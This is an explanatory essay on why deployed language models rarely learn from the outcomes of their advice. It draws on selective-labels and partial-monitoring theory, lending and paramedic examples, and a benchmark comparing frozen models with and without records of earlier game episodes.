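# Can a deployed AI model learn from consequences it never sees?

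## What a deployed model keeps, and what improvement from consequences requires

A large language model is a program that produces text using a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how it responds to any input. Training sets the weights, and they usually stay fixed after release, while the model answers questions or carries out tasks. Researchers use the term continual learning for lasting improvement from a sequence of experiences after release, without the loss of earlier abilities. Some researchers consider its absence the main bottleneck to general-purpose AI. A narrower question comes first: when can a trained system improve from the results of its own actions, given that most of those results happen elsewhere?

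Suppose a tenant who wants to move out asks a chatbot how much notice to give. The chatbot says thirty days is enough, but the lease requires sixty. The tenant gives thirty days' notice, the landlord charges an extra month's rent, and the tenant never mentions it to the chatbot or the company that runs it. Months later, another tenant with the same kind of lease asks the same question. The lost rent is an outcome, meaning something that happened in the world because of the model's answer, but it doesn't affect the answer the second tenant gets.

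### From training to release

Developers build a model in stages. The weights begin as random numbers, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, and each controls how strongly one unit of the network influences another. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text while an algorithm adjusts the weights to gradually improve its predictions of the next piece of text. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* lists the stages that often follow: midtraining, which can bridge the gap between the pretraining text and the later material; supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples of good responses; and reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when a numerical reward follows them and less likely when it does not.

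Reinforcement learning lets a model learn from consequences. The model attempts something, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model's weights based on the score. A model can therefore improve this way before release, but new results usually stop changing its weights afterward. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) summarizes the sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing the weights lets safety testers examine a fixed model and expect the public to get the same one. It also avoids the risk of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities when it trains on new data. Because the weights are frozen, a user's praise or blame in a chat does not change them.

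Leading models still worked this way in late 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says so most clearly. Its *Model IDs and versioning*, which covers models as recent as Claude Fable 5.2, states that the company does not change the weights or configuration behind any identifier that customers can request, and that an updated model gets a new identifier. In Google Research's *The sleep framework*, from October 2026, Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni write that language models "remain largely static" once deployed, and propose a method for changing that. The evidence is thinner for companies that publish no guarantee like Anthropic's, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that developers reveal little about how often they update their models.

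A model's behaviour can change even when its weights are fixed. Anthropic warns that updates to the software around a model occasionally cause small differences. This software includes the router that directs requests, the classifiers that screen them for safety, and the logic that picks each word from the model's probabilities. A change in a chatbot's answers from one month to the next therefore does not show that the model has learned.

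### What remains when a conversation ends

During a conversation, the model works from its context, which is the text it can read while producing a response. This includes the user's messages, the model's earlier replies, any documents the user has attached and the instructions of whoever runs the product. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives a context limit of one million tokens (word fragments), or about a dozen novels at Transformer's conversion rate.

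A model can adapt a good deal within that space. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a few demonstrations can teach it a new notation or a team's coding conventions without changing its weights. This is called in-context learning. If the tenant had pasted in the lease, the model could have read the sixty-day clause and answered correctly. But the context doesn't update the weights, and it is gone when the conversation ends. The next conversation is a new episode, meaning a new attempt from start to end.

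The model's weights are unchanged after the chat, and the company typically keeps a log of it on its servers. The developer may later train on such logs. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* states that the company may use chats from personal accounts to improve its models if the user leaves a particular setting on, and that by default it does not use content from business accounts. The log of the tenant's chat contains the question and the wrong answer but nothing about the rent, because the chat ended before the letter went out.

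Many products now also keep notes, a form of external memory, which is text that the product stores outside the weights and puts back into the context later. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company introduced notes to its chatbot ChatGPT in April 2024, at first mainly for facts that a user asked it to remember. A year later it added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that goes through past chats and writes notes without being asked. The 2026 version also revises notes as time passes, for example by changing a planned July trip to Singapore into a past one. Depending on the user's plan and region, ChatGPT can also draw on files and connected email accounts, which it searches when they are likely to improve a response.

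Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes Claude's memory as a list of short files, one per topic, that the user can read, correct or delete. Claude adds to the files during the chat. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the next conversation uses the new date. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains a separate function that searches old conversations and brings relevant passages into the current one. By default, the product saves nothing about sensitive subjects such as health or religion.

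These features do change later behaviour, and they are improving. OpenAI tests whether ChatGPT recalls facts about the user, respects the user's preferences and stays accurate as time passes. Between the 2025 and 2026 systems, the score for recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, for preferences from 55.3% to 71.3% and for accuracy over time from 52.2% to 75.1%, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. A system could get a perfect score on all three without receiving any information about whether its advice had worked. In the tenant's case, the notes might well record a plan to move out in June. They would record the lost rent only if the tenant mentioned it or it appeared in another source the product could read, such as an email from the landlord.

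### Why a system without state cannot improve

In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues describe an AI system by its internal state, which may include its weights, its memories and earlier inputs and outputs. The system's output depends on this state and the current input. Inputs, outputs and feedback from the environment update the state of a system that learns, while a frozen system keeps the state it started with.

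For present purposes it helps to separate the weights from the context. Write *w* for the weights, *q* for the task at hand and *m* for everything else in the context, such as standing instructions and notes from earlier episodes. The model draws its response *y* from a probability distribution p(*y* | *w*, *q*, *m*). Let V(*q*, *y*) be how well that response turns out in the world, on average, and let the tasks keep coming from the same mix. Expected performance on attempt number *t* is then

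J(*t*) = the average of V(*q*, *y*), over tasks *q* from the mix and responses *y* drawn from p(*y* | *w*ₜ, *q*, *m*ₜ).

If the weights and the notes never change, so that *w*ₜ = *w* and *m*ₜ = *m*, nothing on the right-hand side depends on *t*, and J(*t*) is the same on every attempt.

Individual results still vary because tasks differ and the model samples its responses, but the average, J, stays the same. A more capable model has a higher J, but it is still constant. A very good model might foresee that leases differ and ask to read the user's lease before answering, but it would do this equally well on its first day and its thousandth.

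Notes that change for reasons unconnected with outcomes can also improve the model's advice. A note that the tenant lives in Leeds may raise J by pointing the model to the right country's law, and much of what memory features offer is of this kind. We can distinguish this from learning from consequences by asking whether the note would be different if every earlier piece of advice had turned out the opposite way. The note about Leeds would be the same, so any improvement it brings does not depend on how the advice turned out.

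The tasks also need to come from the same mix, because users learn. After a few bad experiences, people may start attaching the lease, which makes their questions easier to answer. The chatbot's record will then look better even though it was the users who learned.

### The steps between a consequence and a better answer

For an outcome to improve later behaviour, four things have to happen.

1. Something observes the outcome, or at least a trace of it.
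2. A record of the observation survives until someone or something can use it.
3. A person or a process attributes the result to the action that caused it.
4. The attribution changes the weights, or it changes the context of a later response.

In the tenant's case, learning fails at the first step. The landlord and the tenant both know about the rent, but the system never gets a feedback signal (recorded information about an outcome that reaches the system, such as a click, a test result or a complaint). A better memory or training method would not help, because neither would have any information about the outcome to use.

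If the tenant instead returns to the same chat and complains, the complaint enters the model's context, and the model can apologise and give better advice for the rest of that conversation. But the correction disappears when the chat ends unless the product saves a note or the company uses the log.

Even if the complaint is kept, it may read only "I lost a month's rent because of you." The original chat may have covered the notice period, the deposit and the wording of the letter. The model may have misread the lease, the tenant may have described it wrongly, or the landlord may have broken the law even though the advice was sound. Someone has to work out which happened, a week or more later, and a company with millions of chats will rarely have the lease. A wrong attribution can be worse than none, because the system may then drop correct advice.

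The last step can fail even when everyone knows what went wrong. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* describes a familiar pattern in companies that use AI, in which staff patch the instructions, close the ticket, and later see the same kind of mistake again. The system may have accumulated logs and documents by then, but storing them does not by itself improve it, and it may be no better on day 500 than on day one.

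Even a model that can change its own weights needs to observe a consequence to learn from it. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) presents language models that edit their own weights, unlike the usual model, whose weights are frozen. A chatbot that could do this would still have no reason to change its answer about the lease, because it would have received no information about the lost rent.

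Feedback can also arrive promptly and be wrong about the outcome. The tenant might well have clicked thumbs-up that day because the answer was quick and clear. A system that learned from that click would become more likely to tell people that thirty days is enough.

### Who or what does the learning

People who argue about whether "the AI" learns from its mistakes often mean different things by the term. Some mean the model within a single conversation, which can respond to a correction or an error message for as long as it stays in context. Others mean the product, which is the model together with its external memory. If the tenant tells the chatbot that its advice was wrong and asks it to remember the sixty-day clause, a later answer to that tenant may be right even though the weights are the same. The tenant noticed the bad outcome and traced it to the chatbot's advice, and the product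 stored the correction. A consequence can improve later answers this way, but the note belongs to one person's account, so it doesn't help the second tenant.

The developer can learn as well. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant. Users work with the frozen assistant for months, then its developers collect feedback, train and evaluate a second version, and release it. The blogger Goedecke, in *What's so hard about continuous learning?*, guesses that OpenAI trains its models constantly in the background, partly on what its products have produced, and that some snapshots become the next numbered versions. If that is right, the wrong answer about the lease could influence a later model, but it would help only if something in the data marked it as wrong.

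Pacchiardi and colleagues divide learning slightly differently, into learning in the context, learning through an external store and learning through changes to the system's parameters. They leave new releases out of their main account because a new release is not continuous, autonomous adaptation to experience. That makes sense for their purpose, which is to test systems that drift after testing ends. But consequences reach the weights of widely used models mainly through the developer, so an account of whether consequences ever improve behaviour needs to include the developer.

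The developer can also improve the service by using outcomes to choose between finished versions, without training on them. Suppose that version A gives the right notice period in 60% of conversations like the tenant's and version B in 70%, perhaps because B more often asks to see the lease. While each version serves half the users, 65% of them get a right answer. When the developer finds out which version does better and withdraws A, the figure rises to 70%. Neither version's weights have changed, and neither has received any reports about a lease. The state that depends on past outcomes is the developer's decision about which model to run, so the argument about frozen systems still holds for each version but not for the service as a whole.

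Selection of this kind requires models that differ, and training produces them. Goedecke argues that training the same model a hundred times, with different data or just different random starting points, would produce a hundred models with different capabilities, and suspects that some unusually strong releases are partly due to luck. A developer who keeps a model that turned out well by luck improves the product without knowing why it is better.

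It also needs a fair number of observed outcomes, because they are evidence about a whole version, not any one answer. With the figures above and 50 known outcomes for each version, the worse version would tie or beat the better one by chance about one time in six. With 1,000 each, that would almost never happen. Unreported outcomes, like the tenant's, add nothing to either count. The developer also gets more of whatever the comparison measured. If it relied on thumbs-up clicks from the day of the conversation, a version that confidently answered "thirty days" to every tenant could win.

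## A lender that never sees how refused applicants would have repaid

Nobody reported the lost rent to the tenant's chatbot. A lender, by contrast, keeps careful records of who has repaid. But those records cover only the people it lent to, and its own model helps choose those people.

### A refusal leaves nothing to learn from

Suppose a repaid loan earns a lender £30 and a default loses it £70. If a group repays a share *p* of its loans, the lender makes an average of 30*p* − 70(1 − *p*) = 100*p* − 70 pounds per loan, so lending is profitable when *p* is above 70%. One group of applicants, perhaps people with short credit histories, would repay 80% of its loans. The lender's model, trained mostly on other people, predicts 60%. Lending to the group would earn £10 per loan on average, but the model predicts a loss of £10, so the lender refuses the whole group.

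A year later, the lender retrains the model on everything it has recorded. It may have kept every refused application in full, but none of them has a repayment record because there was no loan to repay, so the new data can't move the estimate from 60% towards 80%. Over 10,000 such applicants, the lender gives up about £100,000, and no loss appears in its accounts. The first of the four steps from a consequence to a better answer is missing. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), which models this cycle mathematically, calls retraining on the accepted applicants alone a "naive solution".

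The lender can discover and correct the opposite mistake. If the model had predicted that 80% of a group would repay and only 60% did, the lender would have made the loans, seen 40% default and lowered its estimate. Retraining therefore tends to remove the errors that lead to bad loans and leave those that lead to wrongful refusals. The lender's own tests won't reveal this if they cover only people it accepted. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research finding that tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresent how accurate and fair credit algorithms are for all applicants.

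The lender could find out by lending to 200 randomly chosen members of the group. Taking an action partly to learn what it leads to is called exploration. If the true repayment rate is 80%, about 160 people repay. The standard error of the measured rate is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 74.5% to 85.5%. The whole interval is above the break-even rate of 70%, so the lender can be fairly sure that lending to the group is profitable. The trial also makes a profit of 160 × £30 − 40 × £70 = £2,000.

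If the model had been right, only about 120 people would have repaid and the trial would have lost £2,000, far less than the £100,000 at stake. If 60% and 80% are the only possible repayment rates and another 10,000 applicants are expected, the trial is worth running even if the lender thinks there is only a 2% chance that the model is wrong. A trial of 50 loans would risk only £500, but its interval would run from about 69% to 91%, which doesn't quite rule out a loss.

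### Selective labels and apple tasting

In machine learning, a label is the known answer for a case, such as "repaid" or "defaulted". Lakkaraju and colleagues gave the lender's problem its usual name in 2017, in *The Selective Labels Problem*. In their main example, bail, a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them, so the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same problem with AI systems meant to improve on human decisions, because the data for testing them come from that same human decision process.

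Judges also notice things that aren't in the file. Suppose two defendants have identical records, but one comes to court with an employer who vouches for him, and the judge releases only that one. Released defendants will then do better than detained defendants with the same records would have done, and a model trained on the released will overestimate how well the others would have done. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that the data may only narrow the answer to a range here. Its exact answers depend on the assumptions that the recorded facts account for whose outcomes are missing and that every kind of case has some chance of having its outcome observed, which statisticians call overlap.

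The lender accepts no applicants of the kind it refuses, so the two groups have no overlap. A common correction for missing results gives more weight to the kinds of cases that are rarely observed. In *A General Framework for Off-Policy Learning with Partially-Observed Reward* (2025), this means dividing each observed result by the probability of observing it. If the lender accepted one in ten of the refused group, each accepted applicant would count as ten. Because it accepts none, the probability is zero and there is no result to divide.

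De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail here even when the decision-makers saw nothing beyond the file. They propose filling some of the gaps using cases where experts agree, which *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes as treating a case as a bad outcome if several decision-makers consistently reject it. This is sensible if the experts have information the model lacks. But if the loan officers and the model both underrate applicants with short credit histories, the method adds that mistake to the training data.

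Lakkaraju and colleagues used disagreement between judges instead. Their method, contraction, starts with the defendants whom a lenient judge released, whose outcomes are known, and estimates what would have happened if an algorithm had detained some of them. It provides no evidence about defendants whom even the most lenient judge detained.

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long had already studied a simpler version of the problem in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (1992). A learner accepts or rejects each item in a series, but finds out whether the decision was right only if it accepts. Someone sorting apples faces the same problem if they can tell a good apple from a bad one only by biting it.

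Suppose 10,000 apples arrive in 100 batches of 100, each batch is a different variety, and at most one variety is good. Biting a bad apple or rejecting a good one counts as a mistake. A sorter who is told whether each apple was good, including the rejected ones, can reject everything until the good variety turns up, and makes at most one mistake. A sorter who learns only by biting has to either try one apple from each batch, which may mean 100 bad bites, or skip a batch and risk rejecting 100 good apples. The worst case is then around 100 mistakes, the square root of 10,000.

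Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) proved in *Apple Tasting* that this pattern is general. When one of the rules the learner is considering is perfectly correct, the worst-case expected number of mistakes over *T* rounds stays constant, grows like √*T* or grows in proportion to *T*. The √*T* case does not occur with full feedback. One-sided feedback can therefore cause many extra mistakes, but often the number per decision shrinks to almost zero, provided the lender occasionally approves applicants it would otherwise refuse.

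### When no action reveals the outcome

The sorter and the lender can each get the true outcome by accepting a case. The tenant's chatbot has no equivalent option, because it gets no feedback after the conversation ends, whether it answers thirty days or sixty.

The theory of partial monitoring covers all these cases by keeping what an action costs separate from what it reveals. Bartók, Foster and colleagues (2013), in *Partial monitoring*, describe a game with two tables, both known to the learner from the start. In each round the learner picks an action and the environment picks an outcome. The first table gives the learner's loss, which stays hidden, and the second gives the feedback that the learner sees. For the lender, with a profit written as a negative loss, the two tables together look like this:

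| | Applicant would repay | Applicant would default |
|---|---|---|
| Lend | Loss −30, feedback "repaid" | Loss 70, feedback "defaulted" |
| Refuse | Loss 0, no feedback | Loss 0, no feedback |

The theory measures performance by regret, which compares the learner's total loss with that of the best single action in hindsight. If *I*ₜ is the action and *J*ₜ the outcome in round *t*, and L is the loss table, then regret after *T* rounds is

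R(*T*) = the sum of L(*I*ₜ, *J*ₜ) over all rounds − the smallest total that any one fixed action would have given against the same outcomes.

If the lender refuses 10,000 applicants, 80% of whom would have repaid, its loss is zero. Its regret is about £100,000, the amount it would have earned by lending to all of them.

Bartók and colleagues show that the best possible learner's regret in the worst-case environment can grow in only four ways. The last column leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

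| Growth of regret | When it happens | Example | After a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | One action is best whatever the outcome | No learning needed | 0 |
| √*T* | The actions worth comparing reveal which is better | Lending or refusing | 1,000 |
| *T* to the power 2/3 | Only a more costly action reveals it | Guessing, with the answer available for a fee | 10,000 |
| *T* | No action reveals it | Advice with no follow-up | 1,000,000 |

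The two-thirds power comes from a trade-off between fees and errors. Suppose the learner pays to see the answer in *n* rounds. The fees grow in proportion to *n*, while the error in its estimates shrinks like 1/√*n*, so acting on those estimates may lose up to about *T*/√*n* over the remaining rounds. The total is smallest when the two are about equal, which happens when *n* is about *T* to the power 2/3. A lender does better than this because lending, the informative action, may also be the profitable one. The original classification left out some unusual games with adversarial opponents. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore, 2018) extended it to all finite games and corrected errors in earlier proofs.

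In the chatbot's case, the last row is easy to prove. Suppose a certain kind of lease always requires either thirty or sixty days' notice, and the chatbot has no information about which. Wrong advice costs the tenant a month's rent either way, and every conversation ends with the same "thanks".

The chatbot could use any rule to choose its advice, including one that keeps perfect records or flips coins. Let *a*ₜ be the probability that the rule says "thirty" to tenant number *t*. The feedback is identical whatever the chatbot says and whatever the leases require, so *a*ₜ is the same whether the leases require thirty days or sixty. If they require sixty, the expected number of wrong answers to *T* tenants is *a*₁ + … + *a*_T. If they require thirty, it is (1 − *a*₁) + … + (1 − *a*_T). The two totals add up to *T*, so at least one is *T*/2 or more. In that case the rule is wrong at least half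 the time on average, however long it runs, while always giving the right answer would produce no errors.

A model may already know from its training which notice period such leases require. The proof shows only that the model can't learn it from the conversations.

Feedback can also be informative but insufficient. Bartók and colleagues give a hopeless game with two actions and six outcomes, in which the learner can identify the first four outcomes from the feedback but can't tell the fifth from the sixth. Action 1 is better by 5 points under the first outcome. Action 2 is better by 3 points under the fifth and by 5 under the sixth. Suppose the first outcome occurs 45% of the time and either the fifth or the sixth occurs the other 55%. Action 1's advantage then averages 0.45 × 5 = 2.25 points per round, and action 2's averages either 0.55 × 3 = 1.65 or 0.55 × 5 = 2.75. The learner knows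 after every round which action would have been better, but it can never work out which is better overall. A company that counts complaints without finding out how much harm each one involved could be in the same position.

Even a little feedback, though, can be enough to learn from. If 1% of wrongly advised tenants came back to complain, and nobody else did, there would be only about a 5% chance that 300 tenants given the same wrong advice would all stay silent. Silence from all 300 would then be decent evidence that the advice was right. But the company would need to know that the complaint rate is 1% and not zero, and it can't learn that from silence.

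### Experts who rarely hear how things turned out

People face the same limits. For much of their careers, Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgement and Gary Klein studied experts whose intuitions worked. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that skilled intuition requires an environment with reliable cues and a chance to learn them through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care could spot dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, because infected babies show early signs and the nurses soon found out which babies were ill.

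Kahneman and Klein also cite a review that found poor performance among experienced court judges, college admissions officers and personnel selectors. People in all three jobs turn others away or lock them up, and then don't see what they would have done otherwise. The missing feedback probably explains only part of the poor performance, because human behaviour is also hard to predict. The experts' confidence doesn't help much in identifying which judgments are reliable, since people can feel just as sure of an intuition that no feedback has tested.

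People can even learn the wrong thing from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who was good at predicting which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted.

Paramedics diagnose patients, begin treatment, hand them over to a hospital and leave for the next call. According to *Exploring paramedic perceptions of feedback using a phenomenological approach*, they rarely receive feedback on whether their diagnoses were accurate or what their decisions led to, and many want it. *FPHC Wellbeing Charter*, which covers clinicians who work outside hospitals, attributes this mainly to a lack of resources and perceived problems with sharing patient information. *Feedback for Emergency Ambulance Staff* describes a British scheme that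 reported patients' outcomes one to six months later, though its leader worried that feedback so late might be "a waste of time". Paramedics may still improve, since they also learn from training, colleagues and how patients respond on the way to hospital. They can also ring the hospital to ask what happened, which a chatbot usually can't do.

Kahneman and Klein recommend algorithms over loan officers for personal loans, partly because algorithms apply weak cues consistently. But they say an algorithm needs a reliable, measurable outcome to learn from. The lender has no such outcome for refused applicants.

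### Paying to find out, and what it can't buy

*Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2007) describes a real version of the lending trial, run in 2004 by a South African lender whose managers suspected that branch staff were too strict. Loan officers set aside 787 new applicants whom they would normally have refused, excluding hopeless cases, and a computer randomly picked 325 of them for the officers to approve. The officers made 172 loans. Borrowers repaid 71.5% of these in full, compared with 76.4% of ordinary first loans. At an interest rate of about 200% a year, the lender still made roughly 32 dollars on each of the 172 loans. Karlan and Zinman warn that the profit figure rests on debatable assumptions, but it suggests that at least some of the refusals had been mistakes.

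The trial also shows how hard it is to explore inside an organisation. The officers had financial reasons to avoid risk, and when told to approve an applicant, they did so only 53% of the time. The repayment rate therefore describes only the applicants they were willing to accept on a second look, who may well have been safer. The officers judged another 705 applicants clearly uncreditworthy. None of these could receive a loan, so the lender could not learn how they would have repaid. The lender then merged into a bank holding company before it could apply the results.

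Some random trials would be wrong, such as one that withholds a treatment doctors believe will save a patient's life. For the chatbot, a trial would be useless on its own, because the company doesn't see what happens to tenants after either answer. It would have to follow up, for instance by asking them three months later.

Whether people reply to follow-up can depend on how things went. Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, give the example of patients with worsening symptoms who skip their questionnaires. Suppose 50 of 100 patients improve and 50 get worse, and 40 of the first group reply but only 10 of the second. Among those who reply, 80% improved, compared with 50% of all patients. Collecting more replies with the same bias would make the estimate more precise but leave it wrong. Developers can create a similar bias by discarding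 data, as the coding-tool company Cursor did when it discarded training examples.

Wei and colleagues correct for this with something recorded later for everyone, such as a lab result. Suppose that, among the patients who replied, the lab test is positive for 90% of those who improved and 30% of those who got worse. Across all 100 patients, it is positive for 60. If *x* is the share who improved, then 0.9*x* + 0.3(1 − *x*) = 0.6, which gives *x* = 0.5, the true figure. The method works only if, among patients with the same outcome, the test is equally likely to be positive whether or not they replied. The later record must also provide enough information about the outcome, and every kind of case must have some chance of a reply. A tenant who closes the chat usually leaves no later record that the company can read.

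Another option is to pay someone to supply the missing label. In some fields this requires an expensive measurement. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) gives the example of designing molecules, where scoring one candidate can take a heavy simulation or a laboratory experiment. Developers can save money by training a model to predict the score, but the paper shows with a small example that the best course of action may change when predicted rewards replace real ones. If the outcome never happened, the person paid can only give an opinion about it. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies patients for whom treatment decisions made it impossible to see whether they would have recovered. It uses experts' guesses for these patients and evaluates them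 separately from the patients whose outcomes are known.

Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, study how a learner should behave when rewards are only sometimes visible. In one test, a program moves around a grid containing treasure, a little gold and a dangerous snake. It can press a button that makes most rewards visible, but it incurs a small penalty for every step while the button is on. Their algorithm uses some attempts to uncover rewards it has not yet seen and the rest to do as well as it can with what it knows. When the button revealed rewards only 5% of the time, the program still learned the best route, but much more slowly. They prove an upper limit on learning time that grows in proportion to 1/*ρ*, where *ρ* is the smallest non-zero chance of seeing a reward, and show that essentially no method can avoid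 this dependence. The method counts visits to each possible situation, which is feasible on a small grid but not in open-ended conversation.

Some squares on the grid never reveal their rewards, even with the button on. After enough attempts, the algorithm assumes their rewards are the lowest possible and avoids them, although one of them could hold the treasure. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) explores a less pessimistic approach, guessing the hidden rewards from the visible ones, but the lender's model arrived at 60% the same way. Assuming the worst at least gives a learner a safe choice when one is available, such as refusing a loan. The chatbot has no safe choice between thirty days and sixty, because in the worst case either one costs the tenant a month's rent.

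## Frozen models with and without a record of earlier attempts

The tenant's chatbot and the lender both lack a result to learn from. Several research groups have tested the opposite case, in which a model with frozen weights soon receives the result of nearly everything it does. In the best-controlled of these tests, two conditions differ only in whether the model's context includes a record of earlier attempts.

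### Games whose rules no model has read

A model that does better on its fifth try at a familiar task may have learned from the first four, or it may have remembered something from training. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn2Play Bench*, tried to rule out the second explanation by writing 20 text games with new and sometimes perverse rules. In one, set in an office, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted and working hard doesn't. The players are agents, which are models that take actions in a loop and read what happens after each one. An agent gets a goal and a list of possible actions, and has to work out the rules by playing.

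Ten of the games are identical in every episode. In the other ten, the characters, objects or layout change between episodes while the rules stay the same, so an agent can't succeed just by repeating what it did last time. Agents play the five hardest games for ten episodes and the rest for five. They repeat each sequence of episodes three times, starting from nothing each time.

Scores run on a scale where 100 is the best possible result, or an estimate of it. The main measure of learning is the learning gain, which compares the end of a sequence with its beginning:

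learning gain = average score in the last *k* episodes − average score in the first *k*,

where *k* is 2 in a five-episode game and 3 in a ten-episode game. An agent that scores 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 has a gain of 55 − 25 = +30. An agent that scores 60 every time plays better but has a gain of zero. In the overall average, each of the hardest games counts three times, so that the five of them carry as much weight as the other fifteen.

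In the condition without a record, the software discards the transcript at the end of each episode. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had a learning gain of +0.3 in this condition, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had −5.1. When the software instead pasted the complete, unedited histories of earlier episodes into the prompt, the gain rose to +16.9 for Kimi K3 and +11.4 for Opus 5. The record thus raised the gain by 16.6 points for Kimi K3 and 16.5 for Opus 5, but by only 6 for OpenAI's much weaker GPT-5 Mini.

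If nothing carries over between episodes, the expected gain is zero unless the later episodes are easier or harder. The −5.1 is probably mostly chance. When Li and colleagues had Opus 5 play unchanging versions of the ten variable games without memory, its scores still fell by about half a point per episode. Differences of a few points between methods therefore don't mean much, but a 16-point difference in two separate models is hard to attribute to chance.

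GPT-5 Mini's smaller benefit suggests that a record is useful only to a model that can interpret it. In one game, the agent chooses dishes for a king and sees which ones he rejects. During one run, GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at every banquet in three episodes, although the king had accepted some first-listed dishes and rejected others. It had written notes to itself to keep doing so. Kimi K3, unlike GPT-5 Mini, worked out which feature of a dish determined the king's response. It compared the accepted dishes across two episodes, concluded that sourness didn't matter, used the next result to rule out temperature, and then tested salt.

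The ten variable games test whether such conclusions carry over when the game changes. Claude Opus 5 improved by 3.5 points per episode when the game changed each time, not much less than the 4.1 when the same version repeated. Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, improved by only 2.2 points when the game changed, compared with 4.9 when it repeated. In the office game, Opus 5 applied what it had learned about earlier bosses to new ones, while Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences from the start.

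### Better software, newer models and students

Li and colleagues measured the gains with and without a record using simple software that asks the model for one action at a time. For the runs with the king's dishes and the comparison of changing and repeating games, they used OpenCode, an open-source coding harness. A harness is the software around a model that assembles its context, carries out its actions and gives it tools, in this case a command line and files. In OpenCode, the model can decide when to look back at earlier feedback, run a calculation or check a plan. Opus 5's learning gain rose to +21.3 in OpenCode, but Kimi K3's barely changed, at +17.1.

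Among the newest models tested, Claude Opus 5.5 gained 23.0 points in OpenCode and GPT-6 Astra gained 23.8. Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, 61.0, and the highest peak, 80.1. The peak is the best score in each run, averaged over the three runs. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max improved the most, by 25.2 points, but started from a lower score. The harness mattered about as much as the model. Moving the older Opus 5 from OpenCode to Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, raised its gain to 27.1 points and its peak to 81.8, slightly above Opus 5.5's peak in OpenCode.

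Between 21 and 30 college students also played each game, with extra pay for the highest scores. The peak scores of the best student in each game averaged 84.3, higher than any agent's. But this compares the best of more than twenty people with a typical run of an agent. Across all the students, the average peak was 43.6 and the average learning gain was +10.4, both far below those of the leading agents. The students also weren't allowed to write code, while the agents in OpenCode were. In a game about predicting a machine's outputs, Opus 5 used a program to solve for the hidden rule and scored 100 in two consecutive episodes.

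### Why a raw history can beat a summary

Pasting in every transcript is crude, and researchers have designed many methods to condense experience. Li and colleagues compared four such methods with the raw histories. Reflexion has the model write a few lessons after each episode. ReasoningBank stores reusable pieces of reasoning from successes and failures. EvoTest rewrites the agent's guiding instructions between episodes. Agent Workflow Memory saves sequences of steps from successful episodes only.

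| What carries over between episodes | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.3 | −5.1 | −0.1 |
| Raw histories | +16.9 | +11.4 | +5.9 |
| Lessons (Reflexion) | +14.8 | +11.6 | +3.6 |
| Pieces of reasoning (ReasoningBank) | +8.3 | +12.3 | −0.4 |
| Rewritten instructions (EvoTest) | +1.8 | +9.4 | +7.4 |
| Successful workflows (Agent Workflow Memory) | +4.8 | +0.7 | −2.9 |

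Raw histories were clearly best for Kimi K3 and had the highest average across the three models. But for Opus 5, EvoTest had the highest average score, and ReasoningBank, Reflexion and the raw histories were within a point of each other. These results suggest only that elaborate summaries often fail to improve on a plain transcript.

A summary of earlier attempts can do harm, as it did in a game where players combine ingredients into gems and then fuse gems into more valuable ones. In one run, Opus 5 with EvoTest tried a single fusion, jade with opal, and got worthless slag. By the fifth episode, its instructions were never to fuse second- or third-tier gems. This ruled out combinations it had never tried, including one that would have worked. It scored 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83 out of a possible 791, for a learning gain of about 2.5 on the 100-point scale.

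Suppose there were 20 possible fusions and exactly one worked. After the first failure, the raw history contains one failed fusion, and a random choice from the 19 untried ones has a 1 in 19 chance of success. The rule "never fuse" treats all 20 as failures. An agent that obeys the rule never tries another fusion, so it gets no result that could prove the rule wrong. The lender made the same mistake with its refused applicants, but here the agent wrote the mistaken estimate into its own instructions.

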